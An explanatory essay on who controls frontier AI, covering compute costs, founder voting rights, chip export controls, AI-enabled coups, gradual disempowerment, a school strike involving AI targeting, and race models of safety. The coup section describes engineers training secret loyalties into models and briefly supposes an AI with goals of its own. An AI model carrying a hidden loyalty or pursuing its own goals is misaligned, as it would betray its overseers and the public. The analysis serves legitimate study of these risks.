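The cost of reaching the frontier keeps most organisations out. A large project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At the H100's launch price of about $34,000, 100,000 of them would cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Leading developers now spend far more. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing for its flotation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

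The established technology companies are among the few investors that can supply sums like these. *Market Actors* values seven of them (Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla) at $22 trillion, or 19% of the value of all the world's listed companies. All but one have businesses that depend closely on large-scale AI computing. The exact percentage matters little because share prices move so much. A high valuation is not cash, but a company worth trillions can raise money by selling a small stake in itself. A university or a medium-sized country would struggle to find $50 billion for one year's computing.

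### Votes

Anthropic's flotation spread ownership but not control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of share, of which the public can buy only Class A. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which earns no money but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. Class A shareholders have the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

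The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all do so, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still be able to outvote everyone else. Four of the seven co-founders can direct the Class F vote. If there is no majority among them, the Class F share follows the Class A shareholders' vote. The arrangement ends once the holding company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

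The main check on the co-founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board. It has five seats, one of them empty in October, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That would make it easier for the trust to restrain a divided leadership than a united one. The founders' voting advantage is recent. In August, when The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed the plan, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes.

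Founders have similar power at three of the other four companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2025. Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX with less than half of its equity. These four founders and four of Anthropic's co-founders, eight people in total, could decide most shareholder votes at four of the five developers.

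OpenAI has no founder with a majority. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of the business, although Microsoft, employees and other investors own most of the shares. Such formal authority can be weaker than it looks. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff, who had no votes, threatened to leave, which would have left the company worth little, and the board took him back within five days.

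### The United States and China

Governments also control frontier AI, though their control is easy to overstate. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. They find that Swiss companies are involved in nine of these, but Switzerland hosts only one; Vietnam hosts four but has a local company in only one. Liu and Turobov point out that hosting a headquarters or a factory does not by itself give a government control. The government must also have laws that reach the company and be willing to use them.

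Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may partly explain why it is lower than the share located in China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate, of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

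Advanced AI chips are smuggled into China because the United States has restricted their export there since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year. The United States and several allies also restrict sales of memory and chipmaking equipment, so Huawei has to make its chips through a separate supply chain. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

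These controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent American chips in a third country without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. It requires a licence for advanced chips if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington can therefore influence which customers a data centre in, say, Malaysia accepts.

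China's own government also refuses chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so this stockpile had more than half as much computing power as all the chips Chinese companies officially owned a year earlier. If China's government is turning chips away, perhaps to protect Huawei, American policy cannot be the only reason China has so little compute.

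### Evidence that control is spreading

Open-weight models are the best reason to doubt that a few firms control AI. The strongest ones, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed models, and they can do things that matter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser. The model examined security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. Each hack cost about $1,000, which a small company or a criminal could afford.

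Computing also gets cheaper over time. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 flagship chip but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Performance per dollar has roughly doubled every two and a half years since the early 2010s. An organisation can therefore match a model from a few years ago for much less than the original developer paid.

New competitors have also reached the frontier quickly. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had computing power equivalent to more than 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia itself faces a serious challenge from Google, whose chips Broadcom helps to produce. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. This competition limits what any one firm can demand. A developer that doubled its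 prices would lose customers to the other four, and a cloud company that stopped serving Anthropic would lose billions of dollars in revenue to a competitor.

This evidence rules out one company dictating terms to everyone else, but it is weaker evidence against control by a small group. The newcomer with 600,000 H100 equivalents belonged to one of the richest people in the world, and the main challenger to Nvidia is the largest owner of AI compute. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, which limits how long they can keep up if costs continue to rise. The price of computation has fallen over the long run, but the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 as the largest developers bought up capacity.

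The leaders may also pull further ahead. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and the trend could easily break, since spending on chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year. But it shows that the compute not used for frontier AI today will not necessarily continue to limit the leading companies' power.

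### Access to a model and control over it

About a billion people use OpenAI's products, but using them gives nobody a say in what OpenAI builds next. A closed model can be very useful to a business that relies on it, but the developer can change the model, raise the price or close the account. Being able to switch to another developer is a valuable protection, but that developer will be able to do the same things.

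An open-weight model gives people more than access, because its developer cannot take back downloaded copies. This frees users from domination by that developer, but they remain dependent in two ways. Running a large model for many people takes chips, so users still rely on Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies. They also cannot build next year's model just because they have a copy of this year's, so they have to hope that the developer will publish that one too.

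The gap between open-weight models and the leading developers' best models is wider than public comparisons suggest, because these developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, and outsiders can usually test only what is on sale. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the best public model, which its developer used internally for four months before releasing it. The open-weight models are then ten months behind what the developer's staff can use.

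A ten-month lead matters more if developers use their internal models for research as well as testing. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. If that works, staff with the strongest model can use it to build the next one, and the lead may grow even if every developer publishes its older models. Requiring companies to release their models sooner would narrow the gap, but it would also give more people access to the most dangerous ones. A company that holds back a model for safety may be acting responsibly, but only its own employees can then use that model.

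## What could those organisations do with their control?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that people who fear AI mostly fear what its owners will do with it. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that most fears of AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism", specifically about how capitalism will use technology against us. Klein described the conversation in a 2023 *New York Times* column, which Portside republished as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*.

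Chiang explained his reasoning in a later essay comparing AI to the consulting firm McKinsey. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the main passage. Chiang assumes for the sake of argument that AI will be so obedient that it keeps checking whether it has understood its instructions. Even so, he argues, companies will tell it to raise profits, sometimes in ways that make other people's lives worse, and a developer that sold only harmless advice would lose those customers to a competitor that also sold harmful advice. He concludes that obedient AI could do as much harm as McKinsey has.

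This argument would apply as well to two hundred developers as to five, and its premise about losing customers requires competition. Concentration makes the problem worse because people who dislike how a developer uses its power have fewer alternatives and, as the voting arrangements at Anthropic and Meta show, cannot change its policy by buying shares.

Polls give some support to Chiang's claim about "most" fears, since jobs and privacy rank high among the public's worries and both depend on what companies do. But someone who expects AI to escape its developers' control would be just as worried if a government owned it.

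Klein added that there is plenty to fear when the state controls technology, too. An obvious remedy for fear of companies is to give governments more control, but governments can also imprison people and wage war. Klein then amended Chiang's claim again, writing that most fears about capitalism are really fears about our inability to regulate it, which would make unrestrained power the thing to fear. Companies sell aeroplanes and food for profit, yet aeroplanes rarely crash and food is mostly safe.

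### Power that nobody uses

Republican political philosophers (the term is unrelated to the American party) think that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of such power, which says that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in some of the other's choices, at will and with impunity. This is true even if they never interfere. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still a slave, and will probably try to keep the master happy.

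For AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are unfree to the extent that somebody else can interfere in their choices at will and with impunity.
2. Those who control frontier AI can interfere in many people's choices at will.
3. The people on the receiving end have little power to stop them or hold them to account.
4. Therefore these people are already less free than they should be, even if nobody ever misuses the technology.

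Hamilton supports the second premise with examples from advertising and social media. Someone shopping online for an engagement ring may use a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise. The shopper is working around companies that haven't interfered. The same can happen when more is at stake. If a newspaper relies on one developer's model for translation, archive searches and selling advertisements, its editor may hold a critical story about the developer for another month, even though nobody there has threatened the editor or heard of the story.

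Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that freedom is the absence of interference. On their view, a power to interfere reduces freedom only so far as it makes interference likely, so a company that will almost certainly never use its power takes away very little freedom. If they are right, someone who worries about OpenAI has to estimate what its leaders will probably do, whereas for Pettit it is enough that nobody could stop them.

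Pettit's account doesn't fit neatly with anxiety, however, because anxiety is a response to a bad outcome that is still uncertain, and domination, if it exists, is already present. Resentment seems a more fitting response to it. Anxiety becomes fitting when people ask what the powerful might do next, and how much anxiety is reasonable then depends again on how likely the bad outcomes are.

Another objection is that the argument would condemn every large institution, since a bank can close accounts, a power company can cut off a house, and a hospital can move a patient down the waiting list. Much of this objection fails because the argument concerns only power that can be used "at will and with impunity". In a well-run country, customers depend on their power company, but it must give them notice before disconnecting them, and it is accountable to a regulator and the courts. An AI developer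 that closed an account for no good reason would usually risk little more than losing a customer.

Still, the objection partly succeeds. The argument also applies to card networks and app stores, which have a lot of discretion over people who can't easily avoid them. Republicans can accept this, since being common doesn't make a fault acceptable. But then domination gives people no special reason to worry about AI unless AI gives its owners more power than other businesses have.

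AI might even reduce domination in some places. Hamilton discusses Sparks and Jayaram, who point out that an algorithm has no will or bad moods, so it could apply a rule more evenly than an official. They add that citizens must have equal influence over the algorithm. Otherwise, the official's discretion passes to whoever designed it.

### A coup with few conspirators

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a reason to think that AI could confer far more power than a card network does. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), beginning with how people stage coups without AI. Its premises are roughly these:

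1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers.
2. Many attempts fail, or never begin, because those people might refuse.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work.
4. A few people could control that AI and make it loyal to themselves.

It follows that a small group could seize power without much help from anybody else.

South Korea shows how the second premise works. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers got into parliament and voted it down within hours, partly because many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly. Suppose a plot needs 200 people and each has a 98% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 do so is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If AI reduces the number needed to ten, the chance rises to 82%. Real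 conspirators influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer who might refuse.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to get such AI. A head of state could insist that military AI obey the leader rather than the law. A few engineers could train a secret loyalty into a model that the armed forces later buy. Or a company's leaders could reserve their strongest model for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. The third way depends on how far a developer's internal models are ahead of the ones outsiders can use.

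The third premise is the most doubtful for now. Replacing soldiers takes large numbers of reliable autonomous weapons as well as software, and somebody has to build and maintain them. The plotters would also have to trust the AI completely, because they would have few people left to control it if it turned out to have goals of its own. This risk makes a coup less attractive to a careful plotter, though it would make an actual attempt more dangerous for everyone else. If courts, parliaments and rival companies have AI of similar strength, they can use it to detect and resist a plot.

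*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general criticism that concentrated control does not by itself show that catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues do offer an explanation, which is that a coup would no longer need the people who normally block it. They cannot cite a precedent, because no one has ever been able to replace an army's rank and file with software.

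### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over governments and economies without anyone plotting it. Its premise is that these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human labour and thought to function. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and people lose much of their influence.

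Competition would push firms and states to replace people with AI. A firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human analysts may fall behind its rivals. The companies that gain from this can use their wealth to sway laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people, so when people lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity as a whole could permanently lose its influence over society, and might die out.

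AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. In the United States, more than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, mostly on people's work. A government funded by the profits of AI companies would have less to lose if its citizens were badly educated or angry. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", whose oil revenue makes them less dependent on taxpayers and often less responsive to them. Citizens also have leverage because police and soldiers can refuse orders, and rulers have to avoid antagonising the families they come from. People who work in courts and government offices can use their judgement when a law produces a cruel result. AI could weaken all of these restraints while elections carried on as usual.

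The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway doesn't fit it easily. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Perhaps institutions can outlast the conditions in which they developed. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work, so it has never faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

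*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, questions whether everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies, land and machines, and the income would go to them. Governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. And if AI does what its owners want, it's hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would let themselves lose control. It estimates that scenarios in which every human loses power, despite well-behaved AI, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

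This makes it less likely that humanity as a whole loses its influence, but leaves in place the argument that most people would lose theirs to a small elite. According to the notes, states would indeed have less incentive to look after citizens whose labour was no longer valuable. Their account of the timing is more reassuring, because a gradual process gives people a chance to understand the problem and respond.

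*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that people would respond, and that the scenario largely leaves this out. In it, each loss of influence causes further losses, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and governments have changed course. The rapid growth of opposition to data centres is a small example. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's leverage comes from, resistance will be most effective early, when the loss of influence is least visible.

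### Anthropic's limits on military use

In early 2026 Claude was running on the US military's classified networks, and the Defense Department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without a human decision. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company until 27 February to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

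Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

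Both sides had a point about unchecked power. The department thought that an elected government, not a private supplier, should decide how its forces use their equipment within the law, and nobody had elected Amodei. But a government that can threaten to ruin a supplier for saying no is also hard to restrain, and surveillance law was written before software could read everything a whole population produces.

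Anthropic and the courts could object, but the Americans whose data was at issue had no part in the negotiations. Anthropic's refusal also had limited force because the government had other suppliers. A sole supplier would have had nearly a veto, which might have protected the public in this case but would have been alarming in most others.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the deadline. That morning missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a United Nations mission's figure of 157 deaths. A preliminary American military investigation found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026)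 concluded that the strike broke the laws of war and could not be excused as a "blameless mistake", even if nobody had meant to hit a school.

American forces were using Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. No single commander could have examined them all, but the pace alone doesn't prove that checks were careless, because a hundred officers working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each target. Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

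Accounts of the cause differ mostly in emphasis. KEYT's sources said the military believed the site was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, at least partly because its information was out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the military, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

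*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the internal review. Those officials listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, so the headline goes too far. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

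All of these accounts could be true. A program can recommend a target from an old record, and a hurried officer can approve the strike despite a warning on the screen. In that case a human made the final decision, as the retired general David Petraeus believes, but the software still contributed by producing targets faster than people checked them.

The officers who saw the warnings could have objected. The Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians could have too, but The Public's Radio reports that Hegseth had scaled it back dramatically. Anthropic could not have objected to a particular strike. In June, Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The people in the school had no say. In OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human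 Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), Türk described those who suffer most from war as "civilians with no power in the decisions that led to conflict".

Holding anyone to account has also been difficult. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth's office had passed questions about AI's role to Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East and declined to comment. Central Command received the investigators' findings in April, but the Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence. These changes may well catch the next outdated record, but outsiders cannot tell whether they address what went wrong in Minab.

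### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which can also resist attacks by quantum computers.

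There is good reason for secrecy here, because publishing a method of attack before people have replaced the vulnerable systems would help criminals and spies. Anthropic's earlier behaviour also suggests that it doesn't routinely withhold such findings. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

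Even so, everyone else has to rely on the companies or the government to tell them how serious the weaknesses are, and the official messages were confusing. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin's owners could not tell from the joint statement whether the discoveries affected the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how severe the danger was, while Bitcoin's price plunged.

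The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Other governments learned what Washington chose to tell them. For example, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after an American briefing. A bank in Brazil or a hospital in Kenya can follow the advice to switch to the new standards, but it has no way to ask whether its own systems should come first.

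By Pettit's definition, this is a clear case of power over other people's security, and the companies appear to have used it responsibly. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on whether Pettit is right or the philosophers who care only about interference are. Anxiety about the next discovery is fitting on either view, because the company that makes it may be less careful.

### Would it be safer to spread dangerous capabilities?

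Some AI capabilities could be much more dangerous if they were given to many people to avoid control by a few. Suppose that each holder of a certain tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with it each year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with a thousand. This assumes that all holders are equally dangerous and act independently, but it shows why a small group can be safer even if its members are no more virtuous than anyone else.

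Hacking is the most immediate example. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) explains that AI is making sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more people, which puts hospitals and water treatment plants at risk. Some signatories benefit if the public thinks only large companies can handle powerful AI, but we don't have to rely on their word alone, because the open-weight model broke into Firefox for about $1,000 a time.

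Spreading a capability also helps defenders, who can use the same model to find and fix flaws, and it makes a coup harder because the plotters' opponents have AI too. Wide access is still dangerous when a single attacker can do great damage before anyone can respond, as with a way to break cryptography that is still in use, but it is safer when one person's use can offset another's, as with tools for analysing legislation or auditing a budget.

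*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold the decision-makers to account. People can do both without having the capability themselves. For example, a panel of independent cryptographers from several countries, sworn to secrecy, could examine what Anthropic and OpenAI found and say publicly whether the companies were right to withhold it. The companies mention no such panel in their statement.

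## Why would competition make AI development more dangerous?

In the comparison between five holders of a dangerous tool and a thousand, every holder had the same fixed chance of causing a disaster. In practice that chance depends on how careful each holder is, and competition can make developers less careful. A developer that finishes first keeps most of the reward, whether in customers, investment or military strength, while a serious accident also hurts its rivals and the public. For example, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

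Competition gives AI developers reasons to hurry that a monopolist lacks. Part of the reward for speed comes from beating rivals. And if a disaster would ruin the whole industry, each developer considers only its own share of the losses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the effect of ignoring rivals' losses the "hazard externality". With three equal developers, each considers about a third of the harm its extra speed does to the three of them, and none of the harm to anyone else. A monopolist might also ignore harm to bystanders, so ignoring that harm is not in itself an argument against competition.

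### A race that the least careful can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive mathematically. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

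Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.4, and the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up, while losing is worth 0.1, because the leader would succeed half the time and the runner-up values that success at 0.2. The runner-up would therefore cut its precautions and win.

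To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level until the runner-up would gain nothing by overtaking it. At a safety level of 0.25, the leader scores 0.65, and the runner-up could win only by going below 0.05. Winning would then be worth less to the runner-up than losing, which is worth 0.05 (0.2 × 0.25). The leader therefore wins, with a 75% chance of disaster. The runner-up builds nothing, so its own precautions don't directly affect the risk, but its willingness to drop them determines how careful the leader can be.

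The same reasoning works for any gap *d* between the leader and the runner-up. Overtaking is worth *s* − *d* to the runner-up and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader chooses that level, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*. With a gap of 0.2, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%, and lowering it to 0.2 removes the danger.

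Armstrong and colleagues also worked out average risks when chance decides each team's capability. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), or a third for two teams and a sixth for five. At full enmity the chance of disaster is 1 minus the gap, which averages 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Their general formula gives these averages:

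| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |

These figures depend heavily on how much speed a team can gain by being careless, so they are not forecasts. In the table, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If capability instead ranges from 0 to 2, it matters more, and the average risk for two teams at full enmity falls from 67% to 42%.

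### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

In this model, teams often behave worse when they know how they compare. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities from 0 to 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if each team knows its own, whether or not it also knows the other's. With capabilities from 0 to 2, the chance is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

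A team that knows nothing about where it stands in the race cannot tell whether a small cut in precautions would change the result, but it can be sure the cut would make its own AI more dangerous. If it knows a rival is just behind, it also knows that a small cut might decide the race. Learning that it is far ahead can make a team more cautious, but in these examples that benefit is smaller than the added danger from close races. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger falls between that of knowing nothing and that of knowing both teams' capabilities, because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

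This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow luck to affect the outcome. In their model, a number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1 and 98% of the time at *m* = 20, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 rule of *d*/*e*. In the example they plot, letting both sides see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above about 6, the point at which a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time, and safer when *m* is lower and luck matters more.

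Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War as an example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this claim and, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had 4. Openness about the real numbers might have prevented some of that buildup. But openness started a race when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik, just ahead of the Americans. These cases support the model's account of speed better than its account of accidents, because the main danger from the missiles was war rather than a faulty launch.

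### Can rivals restrain each other?

In the models so far, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a longer race in a population of developers who copy strategies that do well. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. Those who skip precautions work faster but may lose everything in a disaster.

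Suppose that carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but gives it a 50% chance of disaster, and that the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. Two careful developers share the prize, and we count what each earns over time as 1. Two careless developers also share it, but they finish faster and lose it half the time, so each earns 0.75 on average. A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so it earns 1.5 on average and the careful one earns nothing. Each developer therefore earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

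At this speed advantage, Han and colleagues find that when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though developers as a group would do better by being careful. Above 78%, caution spreads instead. Below 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, and a rule against it would cost them money. The calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses, so it is of little use in deciding whether the public should accept the risk.

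Retaliation works much better if the prize is far off, because developers then earn most of their income along the way. Those who copy their rival's last move can then keep one another careful even when unsafe work is hard to detect. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that very powerful AI is imminent might itself make developers less careful.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people respond to races this way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moves them forward 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that always chooses Unsafe finishes an average of 4.5 steps ahead of one that never does. Each Unsafe choice raises the company's chance of losing all its earnings at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development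 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players reacted to their opponent's last move and that those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. Players who risk only their winnings may be bolder or more cautious than an executive who risks a company. But the experiment shows that a race can affect people's choices even if they haven't worked out the best strategy mathematically.

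Fear of the disaster itself can also restrain firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the stronger firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing everything. Both race when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer in either firm's interest, and they can keep to the pace of safety research without government enforcement. At levels in between, racing and restraint are both stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

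The model assumes that each firm sees what the other is doing. If firms can hide their strongest systems for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. This worry is realistic, since frontier developers have stronger systems than the ones they sell. Restraint also depends on firms seeing each other's behavior, so the 2013 warning about information does not apply to every kind of information. Learning that a rival is only slightly weaker can tempt a developer to cut corners, but seeing that the rival has slowed down can make it safe for the developer to slow down too.

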